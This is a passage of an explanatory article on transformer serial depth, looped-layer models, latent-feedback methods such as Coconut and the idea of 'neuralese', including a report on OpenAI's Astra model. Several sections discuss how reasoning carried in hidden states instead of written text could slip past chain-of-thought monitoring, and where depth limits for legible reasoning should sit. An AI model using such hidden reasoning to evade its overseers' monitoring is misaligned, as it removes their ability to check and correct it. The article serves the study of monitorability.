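# Neuralese reasoning and continual learning as possible breakthroughs in AI capability

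## How a language model computes, remembers and learns today

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a sequence of words, calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini work this way. Nearly every leading model uses some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

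Many researchers consider it a limitation that these models do their extended reasoning in written text and that their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed after release. Neuralese would let a model carry its reasoning or memory in the network's internal vectors instead of human-readable text. Continual learning would let it gain lasting new abilities during use, efficiently and without losing old ones. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, placed a neuralese breakthrough in March 2027. In September 2026 the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a technique that runs some of the network's layers more than once before each word. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) described this as possibly a very small but significant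 step towards neuralese.

### From one token to the next

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. For each token, the network looks up an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block first brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block, which stores much of the factual knowledge the network acquired in training, then processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector accumulates information as it passes through the layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

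In the text "The capital of France is", the vector for "is" starts out representing little more than the word itself. Attention in the lower layers adds information from "capital" and "France", feed-forward blocks further up supply the link to Paris, and near the top the vector takes a form suited to predicting the next word. Real networks are messier, and the stages overlap. A final step converts the top hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one token. As *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out, both the conversion to probabilities and the draw lose information.

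Engineers call one run through the layers, from bottom to top, a forward pass. The next pass starts at the bottom again, with the embedding of the token just drawn. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, current frontier models probably have around 100.

### Attention and the KV cache

Attention works by matching. From each token's hidden state, a layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

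output for token t = Σ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ = softmax(qₜ · kᵢ / √d)

Here i runs over the tokens up to and including t, d is the number of entries in a key, and softmax turns the scores into weights. A token whose key closely matches the query contributes a lot, and the rest contribute almost nothing.

A token can't attend to later tokens, so its keys and values never change once the network has computed them. The software therefore stores them in a key-value (KV) cache, and each new forward pass computes vectors only for the new token. The cache grows with the text, so long texts require a lot of memory.

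Attention gives each new token access to cached vectors from all the earlier ones, at every layer, but popular accounts often leave the cache out. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critique of *AI 2027*, wrote that a model's working memory is "completely wiped" after every token, and compared the model to a person who may write down one word every ten seconds and then forgets the whole problem. Commenters under the post objected, correctly, that the model can still use the earlier vectors. Lunt replied that the cache is only an optimisation, since the model could recompute everything from the text. That is true, but the model would get the same vectors, so nothing is lost in either case. Lunt then argued more narrowly that the cache omits the inner workings of the feed-forward blocks, and that later tokens may have to repeat some of that work. One commenter thought this mattered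 little because each block is only a layer or two deep.

Within the network, information still cannot flow from higher layers to lower ones. At layer 40, a new token can attend to earlier tokens only as they stood on entering layer 40, not as they were at layer 90. Suppose the network computes a promising way to prove a theorem at layer 90 of one forward pass. Later tokens can use this from layer 91 onwards, where only ten layers remain to process it. The lower layers of the next pass can get it only if the model writes a token that conveys it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a diagram where information flows upwards and across to later tokens, and comes back down only through the written text.

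According to the exchange under Lunt's post, if the network has to revise some judgement at every token, and each revision depends on the one before, then each revision has to happen at least one layer above the last. The network eventually runs out of layers unless it finds a shortcut.

### Serial depth

Serial depth is the largest number of steps a model can compute in sequence, each using the result of the previous one, before it must write a token. A transformer computes a great deal in parallel, but its serial depth is low.

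If a model with 100 layers has to answer immediately, the first word of its answer depends on a chain of at most 100 layer computations. A prompt of 10,000 tokens gives the model 10,000 columns of computation to draw on, but the chain is still 100 layers long. That is enough for many questions. Lunt's example of a question that might need a longer chain is how many steps the number 27 takes to reach 1 under the Collatz rule, which halves even numbers and triples odd ones before adding one. The answer is 111, and each step needs the result of the previous one. A model cannot work this out in a single pass unless it has memorised the answer or can compute several steps in one layer.

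Suppose the same model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. Each token takes a pass through 100 layers, and each pass can build on the token from the previous one. The first word of the answer can then depend on a chain of 1,001 × 100 = 100,100 layer computations. The serial depth is still 100, because the chain passes through a written token after every 100 layers. Only that token, which carries about 17 bits by the estimate in *AI 2027*, goes back to the bottom layer for the next pass.

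Researchers call this written working the chain of thought, or the scratchpad. Hashim credits it with most of the advances in AI reasoning over the past two years. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only a very limited class of problems, called AC⁰, when it must answer immediately. With T steps of written reasoning, it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of T logic gates can solve. The same paper reports that chain of thought greatly improves accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, especially for shallow networks. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain adds little if its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input's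 length. These theorems show what a transformer could compute with the right weights, but they don't show whether training would find those weights.

Layers are a rough unit of depth because there is no fixed definition of a layer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead count elementary operations, each with at most two inputs. Multiplying many pairs of numbers at once takes one step. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Their toy network, with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, takes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 steps at one billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion, so the bound is only about 2.6 times as high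 for a model 27 times as large.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of operations and give a formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of a hidden state and S the number of tokens in the text; the brackets mean rounding up. For the 100-layer model with hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a text of about a million tokens, the result is 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900 steps. Shortening the text to about a thousand tokens only lowers this to 7,900, so the number of steps depends far more on the number of layers than on the length of the text.

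Depth on this measure has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model above 17,000 steps, and they note that developers have lengthened the written reasoning instead. They count a token as breaking a chain only if it comes from a vocabulary whose meanings the model learned from human-understandable data, so a model that reasoned in newly invented symbols would not break the chain by writing them down.

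Some current models are not pure transformers but include recurrent blocks, which pass a running state from token to token within the same layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that depth can then grow in proportion to the length of the text. However, Sheffield and colleagues point out that several popular designs of this kind have a mathematically equivalent parallel form that is much shallower. They rate the increase in depth in Kimi-K3, a recent open-weight model, as moderate but still somewhat concerning.

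### Training, fixed weights and the context window

A network starts with random weights. In pretraining, it processes an enormous body of text and predicts the next token at every position. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates what small change to each weight would have made the actual next token more likely, and the training software makes that change. Training can cover all positions of a passage at once because the text already exists. In the sentence "This is an example", the input for predicting "an" is "This is", even if the model would have written something else.

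In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts problems by writing out a chain of thought and then an answer, and a grader scores the result. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely. Korbak and colleagues say developers mostly reward the final answer and let the reasoning take whatever form helps to reach it. The reasoning still tends to stay readable, which they attribute to the habits of human language that the model picks up in pretraining. Drawing a token is not a smooth mathematical operation, so backpropagation cannot run through it from one forward pass into the one before. In this sense, the parts of a chain of thought before and after a written token are trained separately.

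Once the developer releases the model, its weights stop changing. Praise from a user does not alter them, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. When a chatbot appears to remember a user from last month, it is drawing on notes in a separate database. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with training data that ended in January, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, so the model's newest training data was already about five months old. Developers can train a released model further and publish the result as a new version, but they have to guard against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

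Anything else the model needs must come in through the context window, the maximum amount of text it can attend to at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this a "working memory", and the model's own output counts towards it. Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Models overview*) and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (NDTV Profit, *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*) both have windows of one million tokens. That is roughly a dozen novels, if Transformer's figure of 25 novels for two million tokens is right. A few products have larger windows. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), for example, advertises four million tokens.

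A model can learn from text in its context window without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt explains an invented notation, the model can use it correctly for the rest of the session. A new session starts without the notation unless somebody supplies it again. When a long session nears the window's limit, software can replace the older text with a summary, and the model loses access to any detail the summary omits.

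### Three separate limits

An AI agent that spent a month on one company's software would face three limits. On a hard bug, it would have to write out its working, because reasoning beyond the depth of a single pass must go through text. By the second week, the first days' work would have left its context window, and only notes would remain. Its weights would be the same at the end of the month as on the first day, so any skill it had picked up would exist only as text in its context or notes. Removing one of these limits would leave the other two in place. For example, an agent that could reason for hours without writing anything would still need notes to recall earlier work, and its weights would still not change.

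Recurrent depth and latent feedback address the first limit by allowing longer chains of computation between written tokens. Recurrent depth runs the same layers several times, while latent feedback passes a hidden state back in as the next input. Neural memory addresses the second limit by storing past input in vectors or small sets of weights that persist after the input leaves the context window. Continual learning addresses the third by changing the model's weights, or a small set of added weights, while the model is in use.

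## Looping layers to think longer before each word

A developer can lengthen the chain of computation between written tokens by adding layers to the network, but each added layer brings more weights to train and store. Another method, recurrent depth, runs some of the existing layers more than once. Researchers call a model built this way a looped transformer.

### How a loop works

Most looped models have three parts. Entry layers run once and prepare the token's hidden state. A block of middle layers then runs several times, with each pass after the first taking the previous pass's output as input. Exit layers run once and turn the result into a prediction.

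Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a network of four layers, in which layers 2 and 3 form the shared block and run three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The hidden state passes through eight layers, although the network stores weights for only four. *LoopCD* (2026) gives the general rule that a model with p entry layers, k shared layers that run d times, and l exit layers stores p + k + l layers and executes p + kd + l. The example network therefore stores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 layers and executes 1 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 8.

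Each pass uses the same weights on a different input. Layer 2 receives the output of layer 1 on the first pass and the output of layer 3 on the next two. Some designs also mix the entry layers' output back in before every pass. *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, found that the second of two passes attended largely to the same tokens as the first. The second pass changed the hidden state more but in a similar direction, so it amplified the first pass's changes rather than overwriting them. It also put less attention on the opening tokens of the text, which transformers tend to favour regardless of their meaning, and more on tokens with relevant content.

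*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that one pass updates the hidden states at all positions of the text at once, so a problem with ten reasoning steps does not necessarily take ten passes.

### What looping adds and what it costs

Looping adds serial depth. If the 100-layer model from the previous section ran its middle 50 layers twice, it would execute 150 layers per token. Its serial depth would rise from about 8,900 steps to about 13,350, according to the formula of Sheffield and colleagues.

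Looping does not add weights, which store what a network has learned. Astral Codex Ten compares a looped model to a mathematician given more time for a problem, and a model with more real layers to a mathematician with more training. The saving in weights can be large. One configuration in *Loopback Transformer* (2026) has one entry layer, seven shared layers that run twice and one exit layer, so it runs 16 layers but stores nine. Its layers have 163 million parameters, compared with 289 million in the layers of an ordinary 16-layer model of the same width.

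Looping does not reduce computation, however. Running a layer a second time takes as much arithmetic as running a new layer of the same size. Each pass also produces its own keys and values, so the KV cache grows too. According to *SMELT*, a 12-layer model looped to 24 executed layers stores half the weights of a 24-layer model but needs roughly the same computation per token and the full 24-layer cache.

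The cache can become the bigger problem on small machines. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, tried to run a small looped model on Apple computers and found that the second pass effectively doubled the peak memory for attention. Processing the prompt in chunks made the usable context 2.7 times as long on a machine with 32 GB of memory.

A looped model uses more computation per token, so it can write fewer tokens with the same total computation. Suppose a developer budgets 100,000 layer computations per answer. An ordinary 100-layer model could write 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a looped model that executes 200 layers per token could write 500. The longest possible chain of computation is the same in both cases, but it passes through a readable token every 100 layers in the first model and every 200 in the second.

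### From many passes to two

Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer in 2018. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), most looped models take their design from it, with a shared block that runs repeatedly and a mechanism that determines when to stop.

In 2025 Geiping and colleagues applied recurrent depth to Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two entry layers, four shared layers and two exit layers. With its usual 32 passes through the shared layers, it executes 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers but stores eight. Training included runs of up to 64 passes, according to *ARLoop* (2026).

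The Ouro models of Zhu and colleagues, also from 2025, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and loop the entire stack of layers four times. Both Ouro and Huginn matched or beat much larger ordinary models on reasoning benchmarks. *Closing the Loop* cautions that both teams compared their headline results with published models trained on different data, so those results don't show how much the loops contributed. In Ouro's own small-scale comparison at equal computation per token, a deeper ordinary model performed better.

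Long loops were also hard to train. Ouro's training error spiked at eight passes, so the team cut the number to four. Geiping's team had to use cautious training settings to keep Huginn stable. *ARLoop*, from November 2026, changes how layers add their outputs to the hidden state and reports much better results than Huginn's with fewer parameters, less data and fewer passes.

The larger models of 2026 mostly use two passes. The Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released one of them in July. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that training the model with the loop from scratch, on 28 trillion tokens, worked significantly better than training an ordinary model first and adding the loop later. Two passes gave the best trade-off, with about 75% of an ordinary transformer's token efficiency and a significant gain in capacity. More passes brought little further gain and made training much slower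 and less stable. Sharing one KV cache between the two passes halved the cache but reduced the gain from looping, so the developers kept a separate cache for each pass.

The finished model beat Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B, which are three to four times its size, on a range of agentic tests. The team had also enlarged and improved its training data since its previous model, so it is unclear how much the loop contributed. Still, the result shows that a developer can put a looped model through the whole modern training process, including reinforcement learning, and get a competitive product.

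Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, scaled a looped model called Loopie to 20 billion parameters. It repeats each layer immediately (1 → 1 → 2 → 2 → 3 → 3) instead of running a whole block of layers and then returning to its start. In a test on a smaller version, this order at first did slightly worse than looping the whole stack, but overtook it after about 1.2 trillion tokens of training. It also makes training on many chips easier, because hidden states don't have to travel back from the chips holding the last layers to those holding the first.

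| Model | Parameters | What repeats | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | middle 4 of 8 layers | 32 |
| Ouro (2025) | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | whole stack | 4 |
| *Nanbeige4.2-3B* | 3 billion, without embeddings | whole stack of 22 layers | 2 |
| Loopie, by Gao and colleagues | 20 billion | each layer in turn | 2 |
| Largest model in *SMELT* | 54 billion, without embeddings | middle half | 2 |

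### Loops against ordinary layers at equal compute

Running a whole model N times multiplies its training computation by about N. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter model, which makes four passes, should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. They use the same multiplication to get 112 billion for Huginn, which is too high because only four of Huginn's eight layers repeat. Huginn runs 16.5 times as many layers as it stores, which suggests a figure closer to 58 billion if the weights are spread evenly across layers.

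Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the exchange rate between loops and layers. They trained 116 small models that all executed 20 layers per token. Some were ordinary, and the others ran a shared block two, four or eight times. The more often the block ran, the fewer layers it contained, so computation per token stayed nearly constant while the number of weights fell. They then fitted a formula for how many parameters a looped model is effectively worth:

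effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once is the number of weights that run once, N_rec is the number in the shared block, and r is the number of passes. At φ = 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, while at φ = 0 the extra passes would be useless. The fit gave φ = 0.46, so a block that runs four times is as good as 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 different blocks but takes as much computation as four. In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion.

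Looping showed a similar disadvantage in two larger runs, which used about 20 times the computation of the biggest models in the main experiment. But φ depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers gave the loop two parallel streams of hidden states, which the model mixes between passes. It fell to 0.38 when they saved computation by running backpropagation through only the later passes. This second change still lowered the model's prediction error, because the researchers used the saved computation to train on more data, so a developer who looked only at the error might think the loop itself had improved.

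*SMELT* raises the fair objection that the looped models in this experiment had less room for knowledge than the ordinary models, so their disadvantage might come from having fewer weights and not from looping. To separate the two explanations, *SMELT* uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts therefore adds weights with almost no extra computation per token.

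This let them keep computation, total weights and KV cache size all nearly equal between ordinary and looped models. One ordinary model had 12 layers, hidden states of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. Its looped counterpart ran the middle six layers twice, for 18 executed layers. To offset the extra layers, the researchers narrowed the hidden states to 1,056 numbers, then raised the number of experts to 288 per layer to restore the lost weights.

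Under these conditions, the looped models reached the same prediction error as their counterparts with 6.8–10.0% less computation at a training budget of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and with 14.7–18.0% less at 10²¹. They also did better in 83 of 96 comparisons on a set of 22 benchmark tasks, and the gain in prediction was largest for computer code. The researchers extrapolated to savings of around 20% at 10²², but the uncertainty is large, and for two of the three model types the range extends to zero. Frontier models use far more computation than any of these budgets.

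Using more than two passes did not improve the results further. In a smaller test, the prediction error was 1.945 for the ordinary model, 1.926 with two passes, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. The researchers had to make the network thinner for each added pass, and beyond two passes the harm from thinning outweighed the benefit of another pass. They trained each version only once, so the small difference between three and four passes means little.

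Gao and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from the second pass. They compared Loopie with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model over 800 billion tokens, and Loopie took the lead after about 600 billion. They matched the two models by training time rather than by arithmetic, and Loopie performs about 42% more arithmetic per token in its layers. It still trained as fast because a model with fewer stored layers needs less memory during training, which let each chip process twice as much text at once. This helps a company that pays for chips by the hour, but the advantage comes from how the hardware was used, and another training setup might not have it.

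Some evidence suggests that loops help reasoning more than knowledge, which would make sense if knowledge requires storage and reasoning requires steps. *SMELT* cites a 2025 study by Saunshi and colleagues in which looped models predicted text less well than ordinary models at equal computation but did disproportionately well on reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), a looped model with four or five passes matched an ordinary model about twice its size on two reasoning benchmarks after equal training computation, though it did worse overall and took more computation to run. However, Schwethelm and colleagues saw no consistent difference on mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, though their models may have been too small to show one.

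Large loop counts make more sense when the number of weights is fixed, for example because the model has to fit on a phone. *Parcae* (2026) finds that the best number of passes and the best amount of data then both grow with the training budget. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a way to train mixture-of-experts models with more than two passes and tests it at up to about 1.7 billion parameters. For a developer who can use more weights, the evidence so far favours two passes, which give a modest saving.

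### Letting the model decide when to stop

A model that makes a fixed number of passes spends as much computation on an easy token as on a hard one. Researchers have tried to avoid this since the Universal Transformer. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, a small trained component called a router sets how many passes each token gets. Easy tokens leave early and harder ones get more processing, as Raschka describes in a note on looped models.

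Attention makes it harder to vary the number of passes per token. If a token stops after one pass, it has no second-pass keys and values for later tokens to attend to. The designer has to let later tokens on their second pass use its first-pass keys and values or find another substitute.

A simpler option is to set the number of passes for the whole model when it runs. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, going from one pass to five raised a looped model's average benchmark score from 36.6 to 46.9. But *Parcae* finds that the benefit of extra passes at run time levels off predictably.

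### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and would make the model reveal less of its thinking. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post by an AI safety researcher, the article compared the technique to Huginn's recurrent depth.

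Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report. He wrote that the "depth of the computation graph" for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

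Pachocki's statement limits the number of executed layers but gives neither a layer count nor a loop count. OpenAI never published GPT-4's number of layers. Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 for the sake of argument, in which case Astra could execute up to about 240. Many designs would fit that limit. For example, a model with 20 entry layers, 50 shared layers that run four times and 20 exit layers would execute 240, and so would a stack of 120 that runs twice. The post on Astra offers a guess of three to four passes, which assumes that the stored network is somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

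The statement also describes Astra as it runs today. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that it would be equally true of a model with an adjustable number of passes that OpenAI had set low for now. Huginn shows that such a model is possible, since it can use more passes than it usually used in training. However, the levelling-off in *Parcae* is a reason to doubt that more passes would make Astra much more capable.

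Kahn wrote that recurrent depth can make models considerably more efficient by reducing the computation for each prompt. Looping on its own raises the computation for each token, but it could still lower the total for a prompt if the model then needed fewer tokens of written reasoning. Raschka considers this drop in written reasoning the only plausible way looping would hide reasoning, and adds that a larger ordinary model would have the same effect.

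Other large developers may be considering the same step. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news article, cites a TechCrunch summary saying that The Information also reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique. These reported discussions don't show that either company uses it.

### Whether bounded looping is neuralese

An ordinary transformer already does all its work between two tokens in hidden states, which nobody can read as text. Calling that neuralese would make the term apply to every transformer since 2017. A model that runs its 32 layers twice before each token has the same depth as a 64-layer model that runs once, and it is not obviously harder to monitor. The post on Astra suggests that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same weights restricts what it can compute.

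Looping also doesn't change how information flows between tokens. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that a looped model still runs out of layers when it has to keep revising a judgement from token to token, such as the range of numbers still possible in a guessing game. The extra layers from looping only allow more revisions before that happens. A model that passed its top hidden state to the bottom layer at the next token would not have this limit, and *AI 2027* described this kind of recurrence.

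This argument assumes that each pass attends only to keys and values from the same pass. If the software saved memory by keeping only the keys and values from each token's last pass, a later token could use them on its first pass. Information would then flow from late to early processing without appearing in the text, and serial depth could grow with every token, however few passes the model made. Pachocki's claim about the computation graph would rule this out for Astra if it covers paths through the cache.

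For a model with a bounded number of passes, the answer depends on where the limit on depth is set. The post on Astra cites a threshold by the researcher Fabien Roger, under which a model still reasons mainly in text if every chain of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through readable words. Such a threshold means little unless it specifies how to count operations. Roger counts about 400 for one forward pass of GPT-3, so it would take 250 passes to reach the threshold. Sheffield and colleagues use much finer operations and would count 8,900 for one pass of the 100-layer model, so about 11 passes would be enough.

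Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks that such limits are far too generous. Irving asked specialists in circuit complexity, reported that they agreed a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low, and called a bound in the hundreds fake. The post's author finds this plausible. In an earlier study that the author describes as uncertain, a model working without written reasoning needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks that take people twice as long. Looping layers probably helps less than adding new ones, but doubling the depth may still matter.

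On the public evidence, Astra's looping is better described as a deeper transformer than as neuralese. To reason at length without writing it down, a model would need dozens of useful passes per token, or a route from late passes back to early ones. The experiments at equal compute give developers little reason to build a model with dozens of passes, since the benefit has mostly come from the second pass. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had already trained a model that kept improving with each further pass.

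## Feeding internal states forward instead of words

Latent feedback gives a model a route from the top of the network back to the bottom, which looping lacks. After a forward pass, the software feeds the top hidden state into layer 1 at the next position, where the embedding of a written token would normally go.

A looped model writes a token after each set of passes, whereas a model with latent feedback can run for many steps without writing anything. If the 100-layer model from earlier sections feeds back ten hidden states before it answers, the first word of the answer depends on a chain of 11 × 100 = 1,100 layer computations that never passes through text. With 1,000 fed-back states, the chain is 100,100 layer computations long, the same as with 1,000 tokens of written reasoning. Each fed-back state also has its own position in the sequence, with keys and values, so later steps can attend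 to all the earlier ones.

### Recurrence by depth and by step

Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent transformers by the direction in which information recurs (depth, step or both) and by how many input tokens the model takes in per recurrence step. They count a computation as a recurrence step only if it must wait for the previous one even during training, when the whole text is already known.

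A looped transformer recurs only in depth, and each recurrence step takes in many tokens because each pass covers the whole text at once. Mamba, which keeps a running state instead of a KV cache, recurs only across tokens, passing the state from one token to the next within the same layer. Latent feedback combines both kinds of recurrence by feeding the top layer's output at one position into the bottom layer at the next. Coconut, a 2024 method described below, takes several of these steps for each input token, while the feedback transformer, a 2021 design, takes one.

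The direction of recurrence matters when a model has to keep revising a judgement as new text comes in. A looped model eventually runs out of layers, as the previous section explained, but a model that recurs in both directions can keep revising indefinitely. According to Mozer and colleagues, it can make arbitrary revisions only if its computation is also sequential during training, which makes training slow.

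### The bandwidth argument

*AI 2027* argues for neuralese on the grounds that a token carries little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one 16-bit number. A hidden state consists of thousands of such numbers. The one in the 100-layer example has 8,192, so it could hold 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, about 7,900 times as much as a token. *AI 2027* gives a more cautious estimate of potentially over 1,000 times. It compares an ordinary model to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing thoughts down.

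These figures are upper limits, and the useful content is smaller. If a model gives a token a probability of 50%, drawing that token conveys only one bit. The network computes the hidden state from the text so far, so a later pass with enough layers could recompute it from the same text. Feeding the state back saves the model that work, and the saving depends on how much of the vector the next steps need. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 on the way to a longer answer has to carry forward only 408, which fits into a token or two. The saving would be larger for things that are hard to put into words, such as a rough sense of which of five approaches to a proof looks most promising.

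A model can also carry more information forward by writing more tokens. A chain of 1,000 tokens carries up to 16,600 bits, but each token requires a forward pass. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes that models write many English tokens per pass while they reason, then return to one per pass for the final answer. Each pass would then carry more information, and the reasoning would stay in English. The post acknowledges that it leaves open how a model could write many good tokens in one pass.

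The same post describes everything except the written token as "deleted" after each pass, which overlooks the information that the KV cache carries to later passes. *AI 2027* accounts for the cache and limits its claim to how information gets from later layers back to earlier ones.

In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call the cached state "depth-frozen" because later tokens can use it only in higher layers. Averaged over all layers, later tokens can use about half of the earlier hidden states, but not the more fully processed half.

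Mozer and colleagues give an example of the harm this can do. In 2025 they told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred took the day off, pulled out a fishing pole and drove to the bank. The model recommended footwear for a river bank, but then answered that Fred would very likely find an ATM there. They explain the contradiction with a study of another Google model, in which the meaning of "bank" was still ambiguous in the lower layers and was resolved to a river bank only in the deeper ones. The lower layers of later tokens could not use that result. Newer models rarely make this mistake, so training can work around the limit, at least in simple cases.

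The bottleneck in an ordinary transformer therefore limits depth more than memory. A 1,000-fold difference in capacity is a poor guide to how much removing the bottleneck would help a model, and only experiments can measure the gain.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave an early demonstration at Meta in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), using GPT-2, a small and already old language model. They called the method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. The software then feeds the top hidden state back into the model for a set number of steps, and a second marker switches the model back to text for the answer.

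Training started from written solutions and replaced their steps in stages. For a problem with three written steps and two hidden states per step, the model saw:

- at first, the question, steps 1, 2 and 3, and the answer
- then the question, two hidden states, steps 2 and 3, and the answer
- then the question, four hidden states, step 3 and the answer
- finally the question, six hidden states and the answer

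Only the remaining text counted towards the training error, so a hidden state did not have to encode the step it replaced, as long as it helped the model predict what came next.

The researchers tested Coconut on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories ("Every yumpus is a rempus"). They built one of the puzzle sets, ProsQA, and gave its puzzles many false leads so that solving them takes planning. They also trained several control models.

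| Accuracy in % (GPT-2) | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, fixed "pause" tokens instead of hidden states | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning on mathematics, though it used a third as many tokens. On ProsQA it scored almost 20 points higher. Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA gain to a kind of search, in which a hidden state can keep several paths open where a written step would commit the model to one. To check this, they made the model switch to words after one or two hidden states and recorded the probability of each possible next step. In one puzzle, the category "lempus"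 had the highest probability after the first hidden state, at 0.33. After the second, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch.

This idea has theoretical support. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a result on whether one point in a network can be reached from another by following arrows. The number of hidden states a transformer needs to determine this grows in proportion to the size of the problem, while the number of written tokens would grow with its square. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes, however, that committing to a token allows precise computation, at the risk of an early misstep.

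Control models that went through the same training stages with pause tokens, or with nothing at all, did almost as well as Coconut on ProsQA, so most of Coconut's advantage over written reasoning came from the training schedule. The written-reasoning baseline was also weak, since it barely beat answering without any reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggest that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck in these puzzles.

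The GSM8K results are better evidence for latent feedback, because Coconut beat the pause-token version by ten points. However, written reasoning still did best on that task.

### What happened at larger sizes

Several later methods tried to guide the hidden states better. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes CODI (2025) as compressing written reasoning into hidden states by self-distillation. The model learns to match the hidden state that a version writing out its reasoning reaches just before the answer. SIM-CoT (2025) adds a second network during training that has to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding hidden state.

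Fan and colleagues compared these methods with written reasoning on GSM8K at three model sizes, and added a method of their own called LOTUS.

| GSM8K accuracy in % | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| CODI | 42.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 |
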